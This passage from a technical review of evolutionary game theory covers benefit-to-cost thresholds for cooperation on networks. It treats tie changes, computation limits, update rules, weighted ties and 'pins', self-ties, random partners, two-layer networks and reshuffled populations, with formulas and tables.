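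The evidence for the effect of brain size is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the threshold when the neocortex ratio rises by 0.5 is 0.5% to 55%. Three of the macaques in the table have the same ratio but thresholds from 2.18 to 24.12. Seven of the 17 species are macaques, and MacLaren and colleagues could not control for how closely the species are related or whether the animals were captive.

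MacLaren and colleagues left out the 13 networks with negative b*, nearly a fifth of the sample, because a rise in b* means something different above and below zero. But these groups are the least favourable to cooperation, and without them the study can't show whether species with small brains form such groups more often. The researchers could have kept these networks by using 1/b*, which passes smoothly through zero.

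### Adding or removing one tie

Meng and Masuda calculate the rate at which b* changes when the weight of one tie changes by a very small amount. This can help identify which single tie to change in a network with a high threshold, without solving all the meeting-time equations again for each tie. Only 4N − 6 of the N² rows in their system change, because most of the equations don't involve the two people at the ends of the tie. Given the inverse of the original matrix, finding the rate for one tie takes about N³ steps, compared with about N⁶ for solving the full system by ordinary elimination. For 300 people, however, the inverse has 8.1 billion entries and takes up about 65 gigabytes.

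They then tested whether the slope predicts the change in b* when a tie is removed, a new tie of weight 1 is added, or the weight of an existing tie doubles. The table gives the correlation between the slope and the actual change in b*. A perfect prediction would give a correlation of −1 for removals, because the slope describes an increase in weight, and 1 for the other two changes.

| Network | Removing | Adding | Doubling |
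|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | −0.87 | −0.55 | 0.99 |
| Preferential attachment | −0.86 | −0.36 | 0.99 |
| Two random communities | −0.80 | −0.39 | 0.98 |
| Communities with uneven degrees | −0.84 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Karate club | −0.88 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Sociable weavers | −0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Golden-crowned sparrows | −0.95 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| Lizards | −0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Dolphins | −0.72 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

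The slope predicts the effect of removing a tie on b* well, but it is a poor guide to the effect of adding one. On three of the networks, a new tie tended to raise b* least when it joined the pairs with the highest slopes.

Meng and Masuda write that they don't know why adding ties is harder to predict, but the estimate from degrees suggests a reason. On a large network with equal remeeting times, b* is approximately

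b* ≈ W/Σ_j R_j, where R_j = Σ_i w_ij²/w_j

and W is the sum of all weighted degrees. R_j is 1 for anyone whose ties all have weight 1. If such a person has d ties and gains a new one of weight w, R_j becomes (d + w²)/(d + w). This is again 1 at w = 1, but it is lower in between, and at w = 0 it falls at a rate of 1/d. The slope therefore suggests that a new tie raises the threshold most between people with few ties. By the time the tie reaches full weight, this effect has vanished. What remains is that degrees have become more uneven, which raises the threshold most if the two people already have many ties. The slope thus tends to rank the pairs the wrong way round. This also fits Meng and Masuda's finding that b* is often highest when the new tie has a weight of about 0.7.

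For removals, the two effects agree, because the slope is highest for ties between people with many ties, and removing those ties also makes degrees more even. But this explanation is incomplete. It ignores changes in remeeting times and doesn't account for the sociable weavers, where the slope predicts additions very well.

Removing a tie usually lowers b*. It did so for every tie in the preferential-attachment network and for all but two of the 150 ties that Meng and Masuda tested in the dolphin network. Adding any tie to the preferential-attachment network raised b*, but many additions to the dolphin network lowered it. Doubling a tie usually helps cooperation by lowering b*. It raised b* for only 7 of 306 ties in the network with two communities, and for 74 of 291 in the preferential-attachment network, which has hubs. Under the approximation above, doubling a tie also lowers b* unless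 the people at its ends have roughly twice the average number of ties or more.

Meng and Masuda also removed five ties one after another from six networks, always choosing the tie with the highest slope. They compared this with the much simpler rule of removing the tie whose two ends have the most ties in total. Choosing by slope reduced b* more on every network, but the reduction was only 1% to 5% larger. Counting degrees is therefore nearly as good a way to choose a few ties to cut to lower the threshold.

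### How large a network can be

The meeting-time equations have one unknown for each pair of people, or N(N − 1)/2 in total. There are 499,500 unknowns for 1,000 people and 13.8 million for the Framingham network. Solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes about 64 times as much work when the population doubles.

Allen and colleagues avoided this by using an approximate solver for systems in which each equation contains only a few unknowns. On a 2011 laptop, a network of 1,000 people with an average of four ties each took 12 seconds, and one of 2,000 took two minutes. They ran the three human networks on a cluster computer with 256 gigabytes of memory. Facebook took 25 minutes, Framingham about three and a half hours and the co-authorship network 23 hours, although it has fewer people than Framingham and the same average number of ties. They think it took longer because its equations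 are badly conditioned, which means that small errors can have large effects on the solution.

In their October 2026 review, Wang and colleagues put the largest population in the literature at about 5,000. They also say that 1,000 people are too many for a laptop's memory, which seems too pessimistic given the run times above. It would be true for a program that stores the whole matrix, which has 10¹² entries for 1,000 people, nearly all zero. McAvoy's newer algorithm does not need that matrix either.

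Wang and colleagues point out that a laptop can easily simulate much larger populations, such as a 400 by 400 grid, but simulation is a poor way to find b* at that size. Under neutral drift, a single cooperator among 160,000 people takes over once in 160,000 runs on average, so measuring this probability to within 10% would take about 16 million runs for each value of b.

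## What changes under other rules of the model

On a star or a complete bipartite network, a cooperator's payoff is exactly c lower than that of every rival defector, because rivals have the same neighbours and so receive the same benefit. This argument depends on who competes with whom, how payoffs add up, and whether people always play the same game with the same neighbours, and each of these rules could be different.

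### Where the cooperators start

The threshold of a regular network can depend on where the cooperators start, as it does on the triangular prism. On one network that Chen and colleagues examined, no benefit is large enough for a lone cooperator, but a particular group of cooperators has a threshold of 42. Their formula for any starting arrangement uses three numbers: the share x of people who cooperate, the chance u that a random person cooperates while a random neighbour of theirs defects, and the average v, over everyone, of the share of cooperating neighbours multiplied by the share of defecting ones. The threshold is

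b* = k[Nx(1 − x) − u] / [Nx(1 − x) − k(u + v)].

On a ring of ten people, the formula gives these values:

| Starting cooperators | b* |
|---|---|
| One | 2.67 |
| Two neighbours | 2.5 |
| Two with one defector between them | 2.55 |
| Two at least three steps apart | 2.8 |
| Five in a row | 2.29 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, if N > 2k, placing a second cooperator next to the first always lowers the threshold. If the cooperators all start at least three steps apart, the threshold is never lower than it is for a single cooperator.

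On a complete bipartite network with equal sides, the formula's denominator is zero for every arrangement, and on the complete network the formula always gives −(N − 1).

### Who competes with whom

In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen and colleagues compare death-birth updating with three other rules on networks where everyone has the same total weight of ties. If a random individual reproduces and its neighbours then compete to survive, the threshold is the same as for death-birth updating. Under the other two rules, selection comes first, and the whole population competes either to reproduce or to survive. Cooperation is then never favoured, and the network's structure doesn't affect the threshold.

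The meeting times explain why. Suppose that everyone competes to reproduce, and the winner's offspring replaces a random neighbour. A cooperator gains a place from a defector only if it reproduces before that neighbour does, so the relevant rival is one step away instead of two. The condition for cooperation becomes

−c t_1 + b(t_2 − t_1) > 0.

Without self-ties, t_2 is always t_1 − 1, and on these networks t_1 is N − 1. The condition is then −c(N − 1) − b > 0, which gives a threshold of −(N − 1). Chen and colleagues prove that this result holds for every arrangement of cooperators on regular networks.

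A star isn't covered by this result because its centre has a larger total weight than its leaves. Solving the equations for a star with n leaves, when everyone competes to reproduce, gives

b* = −2n(n² − n + 2) / [(n + 1)(n² − 2n + 3)].

The critical ratio is −16/9 for a star with two leaves, −2 for three, and close to −2 for any larger number. Stars, which favour neither cooperation nor spite under death-birth updating, therefore favour spite under this rule once the harm is about twice the cost, even in populations of thousands.

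The table adds a rule based on social comparison. Under this rule, a random person reconsiders and compares their payoff with their neighbours' payoffs, counting themselves as one more neighbour. All networks have ten people.

| Rule | Star | Five people on each side | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random death, neighbours compete for the place | infinite | infinite | −9 |
| Random birth, neighbours compete to survive | infinite | infinite | −9 |
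| Everyone competes to reproduce | −2.02 | −9 | −9 |
| Random person compares their own payoff with their neighbours' | −4.64 | −29 | −9 |

The thresholds in the star and bipartite columns are infinite where all the competitors are on the same side of the network, because they have the same neighbours, and finite where people on opposite sides compete. If shares x_1 and x_2 of the two sides cooperate, people on the first side receive bx_2 and people on the second side receive bx_1. The side with the larger share of cooperators therefore always receives less help, and the benefit changes the drift in proportion to −b(x_1 − x_2)². A positive b can never help cooperators, but a negative b can help spiteful individuals.

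### Unequal ties when everyone competes to reproduce

Allen and colleagues left open whether cooperation could succeed under this rule if people had different total weights. Chowdhury (2026) proves in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* that it can. On any network of at least six people with a path that visits everyone exactly once, suitable weights bring the threshold as close to 1 as desired. The result assumes averaged payoffs and weak selection.

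In one example, six people form a line, and the ties between them have weights 1000, 10, 1, 10 and 1000. Person 3 sends about 91% of its offspring to person 2, but person 2 sends about 99% of its offspring to person 1 and only 1% to person 3. Person 3 therefore often replaces person 2 and is rarely replaced by person 2. Chowdhury calls such an individual a *pin*. Persons 1 and 2 soon have the same type as person 3, and persons 5 and 6 soon have the same type as person 4.

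When the pins have different types, a group of three cooperators faces a group of three defectors. The cooperators earn nearly b − c each and the defectors nearly nothing, so the cooperating pin is more likely to send its offspring across the middle tie first. A lone cooperator that doesn't start at a pin almost always dies out before this stage. The threshold is 2.32 with the weights above, and 1.06 with weights 1,000,000, 100, 1, 100 and 1,000,000.

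The thresholds also depend on where mutants appear. These values are for a mutant at a random place. If mutations occur in newborn offspring instead, they rarely appear at a pin, because offspring rarely replace a pin, and the two thresholds are then 11.5 and 1.25. On a line of five people, suitable weights bring the threshold close to 7 for mutants at random places, but no weights help if the mutants are newborns.

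Chowdhury proves that under death-birth updating, no choice of weights makes a star favour cooperation, however many leaves it has. All the leaves receive the same benefit from the centre. If the centre cooperates, a defecting leaf receives the whole of b, while the centre receives only the share of b that comes from cooperating leaves. If the centre defects, a cooperating leaf receives nothing. The benefit therefore never gives a cooperator an advantage over a neighbouring defector.

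On complete bipartite networks, the lowest threshold we can approach by choosing the weights is 3 with two people on each side, 2 with two people on one side and three on the other, and 1 with at least three on each side. It is 1 in the last case because we can choose one pin from each side and give each pin a group of followers from both sides. The lowest threshold we can approach is also 1 on complete networks of six or more people.

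The weights that help under one rule can be useless under another. Chowdhury gives the death-birth threshold for a ring of four with weights 1, q, Q and q:

b* = (q + 1)²(Q + q)² / (Q − q²)².

It is infinite only if Q = q², which is the condition for product weights on this ring.

| Weights around the ring | b*, death-birth updating | b*, everyone competes to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | infinite | −3 |
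| 1, 0.01, 1, 0.01 | 1.04 | −3 |
| 1, 40, 64,000, 40 | 1,771 | 3.68 |

The strong pairs in the second row don't help if everyone competes to reproduce, since all four people still have the same total weight.

*The resource cost of cooperative invasion* (Chowdhury, 2026), a follow-up paper, measures how unequal the ties must be. On a line of six people, favouring cooperation at b/c = 1 + ε, for small ε, requires the strongest tie to be at least about 656/ε² times as strong as the weakest for mutants at random places, and 4,050/ε³ times for newborn mutants. At b/c = 1.01, these ratios are about 6.6 million and 4 billion, so thresholds near 1 are mostly of theoretical interest. Much less inequality can be enough for selection to favour cooperation at some higher benefit. On a ring of six people, a strongest-to-weakest ratio of 51 is enough.

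### Adding up payoffs

If people add up the payoffs from their ties instead of averaging them, a cooperator pays c for each neighbour. Under death-birth updating on a star with equal ties, the threshold stays infinite and the fixation probability is unchanged at every strength of selection. Payoffs matter only when the centre dies and the leaves compete to replace it, and each leaf has just one tie, so its sum equals its average.

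On a complete bipartite network with equal ties, everyone who competes for a place has the same number of neighbours. Summing payoffs instead of averaging them multiplies all their payoffs by that number, so a cooperator still earns less than every defector it competes with, and the threshold is still infinite. On the complete network, summing multiplies all payoffs by N − 1, and the threshold remains −(N − 1).

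With unequal ties, people with the same neighbours can receive different benefits. Take a star with two leaves whose centre spends a share a of its time with one leaf and 1 − a with the other. The centre's help is then worth ab to the first leaf and (1 − a)b to the second. The leaf with the stronger tie is also more often of the same type as the centre. When the centre cooperates, the leaf that gains most from this is therefore more likely to be a cooperator as well. Following all the states of the population gives

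b* = 2/(2a − 1)².

The threshold is infinite for equal ties, 50 at a = 0.6 and 3.1 at a = 0.9. It approaches 2 as the second tie becomes very weak. With averaged payoffs, the threshold is infinite for every a.

Summing payoffs instead of averaging them can also lower the threshold on networks that can already favour cooperation. Two large stars joined by a tie between their hubs have a threshold of 5/2 with averaged payoffs. With summed payoffs, when one star cooperates and the other defects, the cooperating hub earns close to n(b − c), where n is the number of leaves on each star. This advantage grows with n and outweighs the losses from the rounds in which a single star contains both cooperators and defectors, so the threshold falls towards 1.

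If everyone competes to reproduce, summing payoffs can have the opposite effect. In every weighted example that Chowdhury tabulates, including those with thresholds near 1, the benefit hurts cooperators when payoffs are summed and mutants appear at random places. But on the ring of four with weights 1, 40, 64,000 and 40, the threshold is 1.40 if the mutants are newborns. When payoffs are summed in a population of cooperators, people with strong ties earn more and reproduce more often, which changes where new defectors appear.

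### Ties to oneself

Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025) add self-ties to stars under death-birth updating in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, so that individuals receive some of the help they give and can fill their own places. They describe payoffs as sums, but their formula is for averaged payoffs, and solving the meeting-time equations with averages gives the same results as theirs.

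If only the centre has a self-tie, the star always favours spite and never cooperation. With three leaves and a self-tie of weight 1, the threshold is −6.67. The self-tie makes the centre compete with the leaves for its own place, and its neighbours differ from theirs. A cooperating centre gives each leaf the full benefit but receives only a quarter of its own help, so it strengthens its rivals. As the number of leaves grows, the self-tie becomes a negligible part of the centre's ties, so the threshold tends to minus infinity.

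If only the leaves have self-ties, of weight α, a star with at least three leaves can favour cooperation. For many leaves, Zeng and colleagues find

b* → (3α³ + 14α² + 15α + 4) / (2α³ + 8α² + 2α),

which is 3 at α = 1 and approaches 3/2 as α grows. When a leaf dies, its own offspring and the centre's compete for the place, and they have different neighbours.

However, on a large star, self-ties on the leaves favour cooperation only when a cooperating leaf gains more from its own act than the act costs, so this is no longer costly help in the usual sense. A leaf receives a share α/(1 + α) of the benefit it produces. At α = 1, it recovers its cost once b/c exceeds 2, which is below the threshold of 3 for cooperation. For every α, the threshold is at least 1.45 times the ratio at which a leaf breaks even.

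The same is true of the complete network. If everyone has a self-tie of weight ℓ and ties of weight 1 to the others, a cooperator gives itself ℓ − 1 more shares of the benefit than it gives each rival. The threshold is

b* = (N − 1 + ℓ)/(ℓ − 1).

For ten people, this is 11 at ℓ = 2 and 6 at ℓ = 3. At ℓ = 2 a cooperator keeps 2/11 of its benefit, so it already breaks even at b/c = 5.5.

### Partners outside the network

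The model so far assumes that people play with the same neighbours with whom they exchange offspring. Suppose that a share m of each person's interactions is instead with random members of the whole population. On a star, two leaves still receive the same help from the centre. But each cooperating leaf now also helps every other leaf and gets none of that help back, so it trails a defecting leaf by c + mb/(N − 1). The threshold changes from infinite to

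b* = −(N − 1)/m.

For ten people, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is −90 if a tenth of interactions are random and −9 if all are. The calculation is the same on any complete bipartite network.

If everyone competes to reproduce, Chowdhury finds that random interactions also weaken the protection from pins. On a line of six people, the lowest threshold that weights can approach rises from 1 to 1.14 when a tenth of interactions are random. No choice of weights favours cooperation once at least five sixths of interactions are random.

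### A second network layer

People also interact in settings where nobody faces a dilemma. Bhaumik and Masuda (2026), in *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks*, model this with two networks that connect the same people. People play the donation game in the first network, while in the second an opinion with payoff r competes with one with payoff 1. A person's total payoff from both networks determines how successfully they spread their strategy in the first and their opinion in the second.

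Bhaumik and Masuda find that the condition for cooperation gains a term that depends on r and on where the two new types start, but not on b. Where t_1 = t_3 in the one-layer condition, as on a star or a complete bipartite network, b has no effect and the new term determines the outcome, so cooperation can succeed even if it benefits nobody.

We can work this out for two layers that are both stars with n leaves and the same centre. Suppose that the first cooperator and the first holder of the new opinion are the same leaf. Leaves that compete for the centre's place in the game layer still receive the same benefit from the centre. But the cooperating leaf is more likely than its rivals to hold the new opinion, which gives it an advantage if r > 1. In each layer, the expected difference between this leaf and the others shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N per round. Adding up the advantage and the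 cost over the whole history, selection favours cooperation if

r − 1 > 1.5c · n(2n + 1)/(n + 1)².

With three leaves, r − 1 must be more than 1.97 times the cost, and with many leaves it must be more than about three times the cost. If the new opinion starts at a different leaf, a higher r makes cooperation less likely to spread. Cooperation therefore succeeds here only because it is associated with a successful opinion.

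Bhaumik and Masuda examined all 2,763,739 distinct combinations of two-layer networks and starting places for six people. The benefit had no effect in 1.6% of them, helped cooperators in 17.4% and hurt them in 81%. The benefit's effect depends only on the game layer, so a second layer can't make the benefit matter on a star, though it can add an advantage or disadvantage from another source.

### Help that depends on the partner's behaviour

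In the donation game, a cooperator gives the same benefit to cooperators and defectors. But mutual cooperation sometimes leads to a better game, for example when two people who look after a shared resource both gain more from it. Suppose a cooperator gives b to a defector and b + Δ to another cooperator.

On a star or complete bipartite network, rivals still have the same neighbours, but they no longer receive the same help. If a share y of these neighbours cooperates, a cooperator receives (b + Δ)y and a defector receives by. The cooperator's lead is therefore

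Δy − c.

The basic benefit b cancels as before, but Δ doesn't. For a star with n leaves, or a complete bipartite network with n people on each side, adding up this lead over the neutral history shows that selection favours a lone cooperator if

Δ > 12nc/(4n + 1).

The required Δ is 2.67c at n = 2, 2.92c at n = 9 and close to 3c for large n. Following each state of the population for three people in a line confirms the value of 2.67c.

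If Δ is between 2c and this threshold, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector, but each has less than a 1/N chance of doing so. The two criteria for favouring cooperation agree in the donation game but not here, because each type does better when it is common.

On the complete network, a cooperator also helps its rivals, and the condition is

Δ > 3[(N − 1)c + b]/(N − 2).

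In a population of N, the complete network favours cooperation only if the basic benefit b is below (N − 2)Δ/3 − (N − 1)c, so a larger b hurts cooperation. This upper limit is positive only if Δ exceeds a threshold slightly above 3c, which approaches 3c as the population grows. With b = 2c, Δ must exceed about 4.1c for ten people and about 3c for a large population.

### Networks that change over time

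Bhaumik and Masuda note that, in earlier studies, changing ties helped cooperation in some settings and harmed it in others. For networks that are complete bipartite at every moment, the outcome depends on how long payoffs last.

Suppose that a population of even size splits into two random halves in every round, and everyone plays with the whole opposite half. A random person then dies, and the members of the opposite half compete for the place. They have all just played with the same people, so they have received the same benefit, and a cooperator's payoff is c lower than a defector's. In each round, a cooperator is thus at most as likely to fill the place as it would be without selection. Under neutral drift, having more cooperators never lowers their chance of taking over. That chance therefore stays below the neutral value for any benefit, any strength of selection and any sequence of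 splits that doesn't depend on who cooperates.

If the halves change after people have played but before someone dies, the competitors come from both of the earlier halves, so they haven't all played with the same neighbours. Each person was equally likely to have played with any other, and a cooperator's expected payoff is c + b/(N − 1) below a defector's, as on the complete network. The threshold changes from infinite to −(N − 1), or −9 for ten people. Reshuffling thus makes spite possible if people keep their payoffs when their neighbours change, but it doesn't make cooperation possible.
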